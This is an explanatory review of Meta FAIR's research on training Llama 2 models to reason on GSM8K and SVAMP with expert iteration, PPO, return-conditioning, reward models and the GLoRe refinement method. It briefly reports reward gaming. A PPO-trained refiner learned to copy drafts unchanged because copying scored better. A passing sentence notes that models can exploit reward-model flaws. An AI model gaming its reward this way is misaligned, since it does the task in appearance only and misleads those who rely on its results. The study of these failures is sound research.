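# Meta FAIR London's research on improving language model reasoning with reinforcement learning and refinement

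## What did the Meta researchers ask, and how did they measure reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers pretrain the model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, then train it further for particular uses. In this field, reasoning means solving problems that take several steps, each of which depends on the ones before. Models were noticeably weak at this in the early 2020s, when one could write a passable essay but still make mistakes in arithmetic meant for schoolchildren.

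In 2023 and 2024, a group at Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), Meta's AI research laboratory, studied whether a language model could get better at reasoning by practicing on problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model according to which attempts succeeded. Several such algorithms exist, and the group also asked which works best.

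Most of the candidates come from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. Companies were already using it to fit chatbots to people's preferences, a technique known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The success of that technique motivated the work in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024). Havrilla's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Theory and Practice of Open-Ended Reasoning with Generative Models* (2025), includes the Meta work and gives a second motive. Training data is scarcest for the hardest tasks, and a model that generates its own solutions could make up some of the shortage.

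### The group and its first study

Roberta Raileanu, the senior figure, was a research scientist at Meta from October 2021 to May 2025 and mentored both lead authors at FAIR: Alex Havrilla, an intern, and Yuqing Du, a visiting researcher. Havrilla was a doctoral student at the Georgia Institute of Technology and, by Havrilla's account, had co-founded CarperAI, an open-source group that studied reinforcement learning from human feedback at scale. Du was a doctoral student at Berkeley under the roboticist Pieter Abbeel. Sainbayar Sukhbaatar of Meta worked on the group's first study and on the 2024 comparison of algorithms. Four more Meta researchers (Sharath Chandra Raparthy, Christoforos Nalmpantis, Jane Dwivedi-Yu and Eric Hambro) and Maksym Zhuravinskyi of Stability AI joined for the comparison.

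The evidence for the London connection is indirect but fairly solid. The 2024 comparison lists its authors under "Meta" with no city. Raileanu's CV gives no city for the Meta post either, but it lists an earlier internship at the lab in London, in 2019, and an adjunct post at University College London from 2023. The strongest evidence is in Havrilla's thesis acknowledgments, which thank "Roberta" for "the amazing times in London" and mention their weekly one-on-one meetings and their discoveries about reinforcement learning for reasoning. The dates are less clear, because Raileanu puts both placements in 2022, while the papers appeared from late 2023 onwards.

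The first was *A Study on Improving Reasoning in Language Models*, a short study for "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on failures and disappointments at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2023. Du, Havrilla and colleagues wanted to improve reasoning in small models, which are cheaper to deploy than the large models that reasoned best at the time. They used CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

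The researchers compared several training methods. In filtered supervised learning, the model generates solutions, the researchers discard the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. Reward-conditioned learning also keeps the wrong solutions. It labels each solution good or bad, trains the model to produce either kind on request, and requests a good one at test time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a full reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the probability of outputs that did better than expected while limiting how much the model changes in one update. The study also covered distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

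Filtering often beat reward-conditioning, so the failed attempts added little even when they were accurately labeled. When Du and colleagues repeated the supervised procedure over several rounds, it performed surprisingly well, on par with PPO. PPO needs a good deal of extra machinery, including a running estimate of how much reward to expect from each point in a solution, but on these tasks it had no clear advantage over sampling, filtering and retraining. The design was limited because the good and bad labels covered whole solutions and didn't show where an attempt had gone wrong. The 2024 comparison tested the methods again with more algorithms and finer labels.

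### A word problem as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning became known for its success in games such as Go, where the moves, positions and winner are obvious. To apply it to a word problem, researchers have to decide what counts as each of these. In one invented problem, Maya buys 5 packs of 12 pencils and gives 3 pencils to each of 8 friends, and the question is how many are left. The answer is 60 − 24 = 36.

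Havrilla and colleagues defined the state as the question plus whatever the model has written so far, and an action as the choice of the next token. If the model has written "5 × 12 =" and chooses "60", the new state is the old text with "60" added. The policy is the language model, which chooses each next token, and a rollout is one complete solution sampled from it. The reward is zero at every token until the end, where a correct final answer receives +1. Researchers call this a sparse reward, whereas a dense reward also gives credit for intermediate steps.

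The training goal is to find the policy π with the highest expected reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q \sim \tau,\ A \sim \pi(Q)}\,[R(A)]$$

Here τ is the collection of problems, Q is a question drawn from it, A is a solution the policy generates, and R(A) is its reward. Because R(A) is either 1 or 0, the expectation is the probability that a sampled solution ends in the right answer.

The transitions are deterministic, since adding the same token to the same text always gives the same new text. All the chance comes from the model's own sampling. A solution that worked once would work again if the model produced the same tokens, whereas a winning sequence of moves in most games might not, because the opponent or the dice could change the outcome.

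The Meta researchers treated every token as an action, whereas *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), an earlier DeepMind study, treated each whole step of a solution as one action. The study also showed a weakness in rewarding only the final answer, since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Human annotators checked correct-answer solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model that had trained on its own solutions, filtered by final answer, with only five human examples in its prompt. They found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of these solutions, compared with 11.4% for a model trained to imitate human solutions. Annotators disagreed a lot, and the plausible ranges overlap (roughly 8 to 32% and 5 to 18%), so the difference between the models is only suggestive, but both models clearly reached some correct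 answers through wrong steps.

### The problems and the starting model

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains about 8,500 problems written by people, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and the OpenAI researchers judged that a bright middle school student could solve them all. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets six. The researchers estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain an error that invalidates them.

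The set was convenient for the Meta group because every final answer is a whole number, so a program can grade a solution by comparing two strings, and because every training problem comes with a worked solution in ordinary prose. The group's second test set was SVAMP, an easier collection of word problems that Patel and colleagues published in 2021. Both are now outdated as benchmarks. By 2025, Havrilla was describing models that did well on high school and even college mathematics.

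The worked solutions make supervised fine-tuning (SFT) possible. This is further training of a pretrained model on example solutions, in which the algorithm raises the probability of each token that the human author wrote, given the text before it. In symbols it minimizes

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where s_t is the text up to position t, a_t the token that comes next in the example, and θ the model's adjustable parameters. Steps matter a great deal here. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give the bare answer without any working, its accuracy was 5.2%, against 20.6% with the working included.

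The Meta group used SFT as both a baseline and a starting point. For the 2024 comparison, they fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's openly released model family, for four passes over the training solutions. They also ran experiments without SFT to see how well a model could do with little more than the answer key.

### Reward models

A program with the answer key can grade finished solutions to training problems, but not partial ones. At test time, there is no key to help choose among answers. Researchers handle both cases with reward models, which are language models trained to score solutions.

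An outcome reward model (ORM) estimates the probability that a solution will end in the correct answer. If a solution A consists of steps S₁ to S_L, the model takes the question Q and the opening steps P_i = (S₁, …, S_i) and outputs p(A is correct | Q, P_i). The idea comes from Cobbe and colleagues, who called their version a verifier. They fine-tuned a model briefly, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier on those labels. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest score. This raised accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Accuracy began to fall beyond 400 samples per problem, probably because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

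A process reward model (PRM) judges whether the steps so far are correct. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 model solutions. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and every step from it onwards counted as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues also trained PRMs, in 2023.

Suppose a solution to the pencil problem correctly computes 5 × 12 = 60, then computes 60 − 3 = 57 without accounting for the eight friends. For the PRM, the first step is labeled correct and the second incorrect. For the ORM, both steps are labeled incorrect, even though the multiplication is right, because the final answer is wrong. Even with these labels, Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's scores agreed more closely with human judgments of each step than with the outcome labels it had trained on. They warned that this might be specific to GSM8K. When the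 two models picked solutions from the same fine-tuned policy, the final answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. Both also cut the share of correct answers with faulty working from 11.4% to about 4%. The PRM's small advantage required human annotation, which helps explain why later researchers looked for step labels that a machine could produce, as the Meta group did in GLoRe, its 2024 method for correcting solutions.

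### Four scores for one model

A model's accuracy depends on how many attempts it gets and how one is chosen. Havrilla and colleagues reported four versions of accuracy. Suppose a model answers the pencil question 96 times. Thirty solutions reach the right answer, 36. Sixty make the same mistake and reach 57, and the other six reach various other wrong numbers.

| Measure | How the answer is chosen | Result on the pencil question | 7B Llama 2 after SFT, on GSM8K |
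|---|---|---|---|
| maj@1 | One solution, always taking the most probable token | Separate from the 96 samples; probably 57, so wrong | 41% |
| maj@96 | The most common final answer among 96 samples | 57, by 60 votes to 30: wrong | 47% |
| rerank@96 | An ORM chooses among the 96 samples | Depends on the ORM's scores | 54% |
| pass@96 | Counts as right if any of the 96 is right | Right | 72% |

The maj@1 measure uses greedy decoding, which involves no randomness, and is the closest of the four to what a user sees after asking once. For the other three, the researchers sampled with some randomness so that the 96 solutions could differ.

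Voting helps when the wrong solutions give different answers. If the 66 wrong solutions had been spread over many different numbers, the correct answer would have won easily with its 30 votes. Voting fails on the pencil question because the model consistently makes the same mistake, so the wrong answer would still win with more samples.

Whether reranking gets the question right depends on the ORM and on how its scores are used. If the researchers take the single best-scoring solution, as Cobbe and colleagues did, one of the 30 correct solutions has to outscore all 66 wrong ones. Uesato and colleagues instead added up the scores behind each final answer and took the largest total. The 30 correct solutions would then beat the 60 that share a wrong answer only if their average score were more than twice as high. Average scores of 0.8 and 0.3 would be enough, with totals of 24 and 18, but with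 0.8 and 0.5 the wrong answer would win by 30 to 24.

Pass@96 roughly measures the range of problems that a model can solve at all. Nobody can use it to answer a real question, because picking out the correct sample requires the answer key. It is also a low bar, since a model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts will succeed at least once in 96 independent tries about 62% of the time, and a correct final number gets full credit even if it was a lucky guess after nonsensical reasoning.

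This is why the gap between maj@1 and pass@96 matters. For the 7B model it was 31 percentage points, so on roughly three in ten test problems the model could produce a correct answer but did not do so by default. Training can close this gap by making correct solutions that the model already generates more likely. A rise in pass@96 is better evidence of a new ability, because the model now finds correct answers that it did not find before in 96 attempts. Whether the model can find a correct answer at all also affects training, because if every attempt at a problem fails, a sparse reward is always zero and the algorithm has no success to reinforce.

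The two scores can move in opposite directions. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on the same solutions for 100 passes, its single-guess accuracy rose for most of the training, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then dropped sharply. The model was becoming overconfident, and its solutions were becoming more alike.

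## Which reinforcement learning algorithm worked best, and why were the results so close?

Expert iteration, the simplest of the three algorithms in the 2024 comparison, had the highest accuracy in most of the tests. This surprised Havrilla and colleagues, because expert iteration is little more than sampling, checking and ordinary fine-tuning. Most of its leads were small, though. The researchers suspected this was because the models rarely produced solutions unlike their usual ones, whichever algorithm was used.

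### How the three algorithms learn

Expert iteration (EI) alternates between generating solutions and imitating the good ones. In each round, the model writes 96 solutions to every training question, with enough randomness to vary them. A program discards the solutions with wrong final answers, then the duplicates. The researchers add the rest to the solutions from earlier rounds and fine-tune on the whole set, with the same loss and settings as in SFT. They repeat this until accuracy on a separate validation set stops rising. The "expert" is the model plus the filter. Together they do better than the model alone, and fine-tuning passes some of that advantage to the model. The game-playing program AlphaZero used a tree search in place of the filter.

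Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original base model, so only the collected solutions carry over. Havrilla and colleagues found this reset crucial for the best results.

PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, learns from wrong solutions as well as right ones and adjusts the probability of each token separately. In the Meta experiments, the model wrote 1,024 solutions at a time, four for each of 256 questions, trained on them and then wrote a new batch. For each token, PPO estimates an advantage:

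$$\hat{A}_t \approx Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

V is the expected reward given the text so far, and Q is the expected reward once the model has added the token a_t. Suppose a model partway through the pencil problem would reach the right answer 40% of the time. If it then writes "3 × 8 = 24" and its chances rise to 70%, that step has an advantage of about 0.3. If it writes "60 − 3 = 57" instead, its chances fall almost to zero and the advantage is about −0.4.

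PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others by maximizing

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here π_old is the model that wrote the batch, and ρ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The clip function removes any benefit from pushing that ratio beyond a set range. If ε is 0.2, for example, and a good token's probability starts at 0.50, raising it above 0.60 on one batch brings no further benefit. This makes it reasonably safe to train on the same batch several times (four here), whereas simpler methods make a single update and then need new data.

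Small changes can still add up over many batches, so the researchers added a penalty on the model's KL divergence from its starting point, which measures how far its token probabilities have moved. The penalty had a weight of 0.05, and they found it critical for preventing collapse after more than about a hundred updates. They suspected it was necessary because of the strange text of GSM8K solutions, which mix broken sentences with calculations in tags.

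Return-conditioned reinforcement learning (RCRL) uses failed attempts by labeling them. The best EI model wrote a set of solutions, and the researchers had it continue several times from the end of each step. If at least half of the continuations reached the right answer, the step received the label GOOD, and otherwise BAD. The researchers then trained the base model to predict each token from both the preceding text and the label g_t, by minimizing

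$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, g_t)$$

At test time, the researchers asked the model for a GOOD step every time. The 2023 study had labeled only whole solutions, so the step labels tested whether finer labeling would make failures more useful.

### The scores

With SFT data available, the main results on GSM8K were as follows:

| Method | maj@1, 7B | maj@1, 13B | pass@96, 7B | pass@96, 13B |
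|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 53% | 80% | 88% |
| Expert iteration with ORM | 48% | 53% | 81% | 87% |
| PPO, sparse reward | 44% | 51% | 77% | 85% |
| PPO, sparse reward with ORM | 46% | 51% | 79% | 83% |
| PPO, dense reward from reference solutions | 43% | 50% | 71% | 81% |
| PPO, dense reward from ORM | 46% | 51% | 76% | 83% |
| RCRL | 45% | 51% | 73% | 83% |

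Every method improved on SFT in maj@1. EI gained seven points with the smaller model and five with the larger, and it stopped improving after two rounds.

RCRL trained on solutions from the best EI model and still scored below it. When the researchers let the RCRL model choose its own labels, it often wrote BAD before a valid step and went on to reach the right answer, so it evidently hadn't learned what the labels meant. In a smaller experiment with whole-solution labels, the researchers varied the mix of good and bad examples. The model that generated the data scored 17%. RCRL scored 18% with ten or a hundred good examples for each bad one, but only 15% with equal numbers. The main RCRL runs used an equal mix, so their scores may understate what the method could do.

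The researchers also ran EI and PPO without SFT. Apart from two worked examples in the prompt, the models had only the answer key to learn from. Each cell below gives the 7B score, then the 13B score.

| Method, without SFT | GSM8K maj@1 | GSM8K pass@96 | SVAMP maj@1 | SVAMP pass@96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 5% / 3% | 22% / 27% | 6% / 5% | 30% / 36% |
| Expert iteration | 31% / 40% | 45% / 83% | 58% / 69% | 70% / 93% |
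| PPO, sparse reward | 32% / 41% | 50% / 83% | 44% / 51% | 72% / 89% |

PPO led by one point on GSM8K, while EI led by 14 and 18 points on SVAMP. The 7B PPO and EI models had almost the same pass@96 on SVAMP, so they could solve a similar range of problems, but the EI model was much more likely to give the right answer by default. On GSM8K, both algorithms came within ten points of SFT's maj@1 without the roughly 7,500 human solutions used to train the SFT model.

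### What extra guidance added

Havrilla and colleagues also tested dense rewards, one of which gave credit for each step that matched the reference solution. Compared with the sparse reward, it lowered the 7B model's maj@1 by one point and its pass@96 by six. The researchers thought the reward pushed the model towards the exact training solutions. A model that solved the pencil problem by a different valid route would get no credit for its intermediate steps.

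Adding an ORM's score to the sparse reward raised 7B PPO from 44% to 46% but did not improve the accuracy of 13B PPO or EI. It did help both algorithms reach their final accuracy with fewer samples. In the GSM8K runs without SFT, it lowered the final maj@1 of both algorithms by three points at both sizes. The researchers suspected that a larger reward model would reduce accuracy less, but doubted that it would work better than checking against the answer key. An ORM is trained on the same right and wrong final answers, so its score adds no independent information about which solutions are correct. PPO's value estimates also already spread credit over the steps, which may be another reason dense rewards added so little.

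Two curricula, which control the order and difficulty of practice, also did no better than ordinary PPO. In backtracking, the model starts near the end of a reference solution, then starts one step earlier each time it succeeds. Prioritized level replay favors problems with large advantages, positive or negative, because these are likely to be neither too easy nor too hard. The researchers thought backtracking might work better on harder problems with more steps.

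The researchers also tried training on generated questions. One model wrote new solutions in the style of the training set, and another wrote a question to fit each solution. The student then attempted each question 20 times, and the researchers kept the questions where it reached the intended answer about half the time. Training on both these and the real questions gave a maj@1 of 34 to 38%, compared with 41% for the real questions alone.

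The reason was clear from the questions. In one, 100 musicians go on a skiing trip, and 40% are beginners, 30% intermediate and 50% advanced. The student has to find how many people went. The correct answer is 100, but the intended answer was 120, the sum of the percentages. The student made the same mistake 47% of the time, so the filter treated a broken question as one of ideal difficulty. The two models had learned from similar data and had the same weaknesses.

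### How firm is the ranking?

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalog. For a score near 50%, the standard error from the choice of questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1319}} \approx 0.014$$

or about 1.4 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about two points if the errors are independent. EI's seven-point gain over SFT with the 7B model is well outside that range. Its four-point lead over sparse PPO is suggestive, but its two-point lead over PPO with an ORM could easily be chance, as could its two-point lead over PPO with the 13B model. PPO's one-point lead without SFT means very little. All the methods answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might detect smaller differences. On the other hand, these figures ignore the luck of individual training runs. The SVAMP gaps are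 large enough to be convincing even with a test set of a few hundred questions.

In the workshop version of the paper, Havrilla and colleagues wrote that EI consistently had the highest accuracy. Their original wording, that all the algorithms performed comparably and EI was best in most cases, fits the tables better.

The PPO and EI runs also differed in ways other than the algorithm. PPO trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added parameters trained in place of the full network. The researchers reported that these made training more stable without hurting performance, but EI used the ordinary SFT procedure. PPO started from the SFT model, whereas EI went back to the base model in each round. With SFT data, PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 rollouts, while EI used at least ten times as many. Both still took about a day to train, because PPO needs more memory and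 generates samples more slowly. The comparison is reasonable for someone with a fixed amount of computing time, and EI is the better choice in that case, but the comparison can't show which algorithm learns more from the same number of attempts.

The researchers ran EI without SFT on GSM8K with four samples per question instead of 96. They concluded that EI then needed about as many samples as PPO, but its accuracy was a few points lower. PPO was already slightly ahead in that setting, so PPO probably has a real advantage when samples are scarce.

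The paper's sample counts are also inconsistent. The number of samples needed is a few thousand in the introduction, about 60,000 in the conclusion and up to about a million in the abstract. An appendix calculates the million as five rounds of four samples on each of 7,000 questions, but that comes to 140,000, which is more than four times the 30,000 rollouts that PPO needed on GSM8K without SFT. A single round with 96 samples per question takes about 672,000 samples, so the two-round runs that produced EI's best scores used well over a million.

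### Did the models explore?

One reason Havrilla and colleagues gave for the similar results is that, in word problems, the same action always leads to the same result. Imitating successful attempts works well in such settings, whereas PPO tends to have more of an advantage when results vary. The researchers didn't expect the ranking to carry over to training on human preferences, where earlier studies had found PPO ahead. There, a language model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, and PPO offers some protection by limiting how much the language model changes.

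The researchers put more emphasis on another reason, limited exploration. Training converged quickly, which suggested to them that the models were mostly drawing on what they already knew. Richer rewards also made little difference, as one would expect if the models weren't producing new kinds of solutions to reward. But both observations could have other explanations. Training may have converged quickly because GSM8K problems are short and fairly easy, and the ORM may have been too weak to help.

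The pass@96 scores are more direct evidence. EI raised the share of problems that the 7B model could solve within 96 attempts from 72% to 80%, but much of that gain was a recovery of variety that extra SFT had removed. The SFT model scored 76% after two passes over the data and 72% after four.

| 7B model on GSM8K | maj@1 | pass@96 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, two passes | 36% | 76% |
| SFT, four passes | 41% | 72% |
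| PPO after two passes of SFT | 43% | 80% |
| PPO after four passes of SFT | 44% | 77% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 80% |

The two-pass model produced an average of 3.7 different correct solutions when sampled 96 times on each training question, compared with 2.9 for the four-pass model. PPO raised the two-pass model's maj@1 by seven points and the four-pass model's by three. PPO from the two-pass model also matched EI's pass@96, so EI's wider range of solutions in the main results may be partly because it starts fresh from the base model.

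Havrilla and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly improved maj@1 and found few solutions that light SFT could not. As evidence, they noted that most models of the same size were within three points of the best pass@96, but in their own table the 7B models range from 71% to 81%. The four-point gap between light SFT and EI is also about twice its standard error. The gap is modest, but "no new solutions" would be too strong a reading. The researchers reported the two-pass comparison only for the 7B model.

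The runs without SFT are harder to fit into this account, because if pass@96 measures what a model can already do, these models learned a great deal. On GSM8K, the 13B model's pass@96 rose from 27% to 83%, so on more than half of the test problems it went from no success in 96 attempts to at least one. On SVAMP, EI raised the model's pass@96 from 36% to 93%.

Part of the gain may have come from learning how to format an answer. The grading program can only credit a final answer in a form it recognizes, and a model given only two examples may often fail to provide one. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten but uses the right format only one time in twenty. It will get credit on one attempt in 200, so 96 attempts will include a credited answer only about 38% of the time. Once the model has learned the format, 96 attempts will almost certainly include one, even though its arithmetic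 is no better.

The odd scores before training fit this explanation. The 13B model got 3% with greedy decoding, less than the 7B model, but 18% by majority vote. The researchers also found that the untrained models often collapsed during PPO when sampled at a high temperature, so they lowered it from 0.7 to 0.2 for those runs. They tested at 0.7, which may have made the starting pass@96 too low. But nobody measured how many early failures were due to format, and it isn't clear why learning the format would add 56 points for the 13B model on GSM8K and only 23 to 28 for the 7B.

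After training without SFT, the 13B model's pass@96 was 83%, almost the same as SFT's 84%. This is consistent with the view that reinforcement learning doesn't explore far beyond what SFT can reach. The stronger view, that the models hardly moved beyond what they had learned in pretraining, is much less certain.

### Did training make the solutions more alike?

The researchers also measured variety in the EI runs without SFT by counting how many solutions differed in their exact text and how many differed in their sequence of calculations. Both counts rose over the first two rounds, when accuracy was also rising fastest. After that, the variety of calculations leveled off or fell slightly, even though almost every solution from the 13B model had unique wording by the fourth round. This is probably the best evidence in the paper for limited exploration, because it doesn't depend on how a program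 grades the answers.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), which Raileanu, Hambro and Nalmpantis also worked on, seems to conflict with the finding that reinforcement learning preserves variety. It compared SFT with PPO trained on human preferences. Kirk and colleagues had 7-billion-parameter models write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. The PPO model's summaries of a given post were much more alike than the SFT model's, both in their word sequences and in their meaning as measured by a sentence-embedding model. A third measure, based on how often the summaries contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference.

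Havrilla and colleagues cited this work for another finding, that models trained with human feedback did better than SFT models on unfamiliar inputs. They thought this fit their view that reinforcement learning overfits less than SFT. They didn't discuss how the drop in variety reported in that work fit with their own finding that reinforcement learning improved both maj@1 and pass@96.

The two results are compatible because pass@96 measures whether at least one of 96 answers is correct, not how much the answers differ. A model could write 96 nearly identical solutions to every problem and still have a high pass@96 if they were right. The rewards also differed, since an answer key gives every correct solution the same reward, whereas a model of human preferences can favor a particular style. The baseline matters too, because Havrilla and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with an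 SFT model whose solutions had become less varied through repeated training on a small dataset.

Kirk and colleagues also tried to recover the lost variety with a stronger KL penalty, which should keep the model closer to its more varied starting point. Performance fell, as they expected, but variety also fell, so keeping a model near its starting point doesn't guarantee that it will stay varied.

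In the 2025 thesis, Havrilla still held that reinforcement learning had left the models' ability to explore largely unchanged, and described the group's next project, training models to find and correct their own mistakes, as an attempt to improve that ability.

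## How does GLoRe decide when, where and how to correct a solution?

The simplest way to teach a model to correct mistakes is to show it a draft solution and train it to write a better one. In *GLoRe* (short for global and local refinements), Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on GSM8K, and accuracy barely improved. An SFT model wrote the drafts, 36% of which were correct. Training the refiner (the model that rewrites drafts) with expert iteration raised accuracy to 39%, but with PPO it stayed at 36% because the refiner had learned to repeat the draft's answer.

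In the PPO run, the reward encouraged the refiner to copy drafts unchanged. It was +1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, −1 for the reverse and 0 otherwise. If 64% of drafts are wrong, and the refiner initially fixes 10% of those and spoils 20% of the right ones, its average reward is 0.64 × 0.10 − 0.36 × 0.20, or about −0.01. Copying every draft would score slightly better, at exactly zero. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the model also collapsed into copying when the researchers removed it, added an ORM's score to the reward or had the model write both the draft and the correction. They attributed this to a bias towards copying, which left PPO with few real corrections to reinforce.

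Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had already found a similar weakness in much larger models by prompting them to review their own answers without extra training. After two rounds of review, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of 200 questions. GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3%. That figure overstates its ability to correct itself, because the key let it retry wrong answers without risking right ones. Still, the result suggests that the models' main problem was judging whether an answer needed correction.

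GLoRe therefore splits the task between separate models. An ORM decides when a draft needs correction, a new kind of reward model finds the first error, and the refiner only has to fix it.

### Why a hard step can look like a wrong one

An ORM gives a score after every step, so the obvious way to find an error is to look for the first step where the score drops to 0.5 or below. The trouble is that the ORM's step labels depend only on the final answer. Among all the solutions that share an opening P_i, the average label is the fraction that the student (the model that wrote them) finished correctly. The ORM therefore approximates the student's value function:

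$$\mathrm{ORM}(Q, P_i) \approx V^{\pi}(Q, P_i) = p(\text{correct answer} \mid Q, P_i, \pi)$$

If the student is bad at division, an ORM will give a low score to a valid step that leads to a division. In one test, a 7B ORM rejected 42% of the correct solutions to its own training problems. ORMs also transferred poorly between students. On solutions from the expert iteration model, an ORM trained on that model's output scored 64%, while one trained on the SFT model's output scored 58%. On the SFT model's solutions, the first ORM scored 51% and the second scored 56%.

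Havrilla and colleagues wanted a score that didn't depend on the student's weaknesses, so they trained a stepwise outcome reward model (SORM) to approximate V*, the value function of an ideal solver that succeeds from any valid step. V* is 1 if the solution so far contains no mistake and 0 if it contains one that will make the answer wrong. Since no such solver was available, they had the student continue from each step eight times and labeled the step valid if at least one continuation reached the right answer. One success is enough in principle, because an ideal solver could repeat it.

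Suppose the student succeeds from a valid step 25% of the time. The ORM's target is 0.25, so it will treat the step as an error. The SORM's label is wrong only if all eight continuations fail, which has a probability of

$$(1 - 0.25)^8 \approx 0.10$$

The SORM's label is therefore right about 90% of the time. But if the student succeeds only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail with a probability of 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so most such steps get the wrong label. The SORM is less pessimistic than the ORM, but its labels still depend on the student sometimes finishing the problem.

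A bad step can also be mislabeled as valid, because the student can recover from it. In the pencil problem, the student might follow the wrong step "60 − 3 = 57" with a continuation that ignores the 57, starts again and reaches 36. To prevent this, the researchers accepted a continuation only if its text contained each earlier intermediate result. Here 57 never appears again, so the continuation doesn't count. They also labeled every step before a valid step as valid, including some steps where all eight continuations had failed. Finally, they balanced the valid and invalid labels at each position in a solution. Without this, the SORM tended to classify early steps as valid and late ones as invalid, whatever they contained.

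The researchers checked the labels for 257 steps from 64 solutions by hand and agreed with 94% of the labels. This is good evidence that the method works on GSM8K, where the problems are short and the student can often finish them.

### How the refiner learns to use the marker

The refiner's training data also came entirely from the student's attempts. For global refinement, which rewrites a whole solution, the researchers paired a wrong solution with a right one to the same question. For local refinement, they took a wrong solution, found the first step labeled invalid through sampling, and paired the solution with a successful continuation from the step before it. They already had these continuations from labeling the SORM's data.

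The position of a "BAD" marker indicates which kind of correction the refiner should make. The marker goes before the first wrong step for local refinement and at the start of the draft for global refinement, so one model can learn both. At test time, the SORM places the local marker before the first step it scores below 0.5.

In the pencil problem, the marker would go before "60 − 3 = 57". A local refinement would keep "5 × 12 = 60" and continue with "3 × 8 = 24" and "60 − 24 = 36". Local refinement works well when a nearly finished draft has one error. Global refinement works better when the draft is valid so far but is heading towards a step the student can't do, such as dividing by a fraction, because the refiner can choose another approach.

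The researchers also tried putting the marker after the step from which the student seemed most likely to succeed, whether or not the next step was wrong. This fixed only 14% of the 7B student's wrong drafts, compared with 21% when the SORM marked the first error. They suspected that the ORM's scores for intermediate steps were too noisy to find the best point.

After the refiner produces one global and one local refinement, the ORM scores both along with the original draft, and the highest-scoring solution becomes the answer. The draft is therefore corrected only if a refinement scores higher.

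### What the corrections achieved

On GSM8K with the 13B models, the SORM judged 81% of steps correctly and the ORM 73%. But this comparison favors the SORM, because the researchers used the same sampling method to make the test labels and the SORM's training labels. The ORM was better at predicting whether the final answer was right, with 85% accuracy to the SORM's 80%. Its tendency to predict failure probably helps here, because a student that usually fails at division is likely to fail again. This is why GLoRe uses the ORM for the final choice and the SORM only to find errors. On the easier SVAMP problems, the 13B ORM judged 85% of steps correctly, only two points below the SORM.

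The table gives the percentage of the student's wrong drafts that each kind of refinement fixed. In the last two rows, a draft counts as fixed if either refinement was right.

| Refinement | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | SVAMP, 7B | SVAMP, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 20% | 28% | 14% | 26% |
| Local, error found by ORM | 18% | 26% | 9% | 23% |
| Local, error found by SORM | 21% | 28% | 11% | 24% |
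| Global and local, with ORM | 25% | 38% | 17% | 35% |
| Global and local, with SORM | 28% | 41% | 19% | 37% |

The problems that global and local refinement fixed are better described as partially disjoint than largely disjoint, though the researchers used both descriptions. With the 13B models on GSM8K, each kind alone fixed about 28% of the wrong drafts and the two together fixed 41%, so about 15% were fixed by both, more than half of what either fixed alone. Some of the gain from combining them may come from having a second try. A comparison with two different global refinements would have tested this, but the researchers didn't report one.

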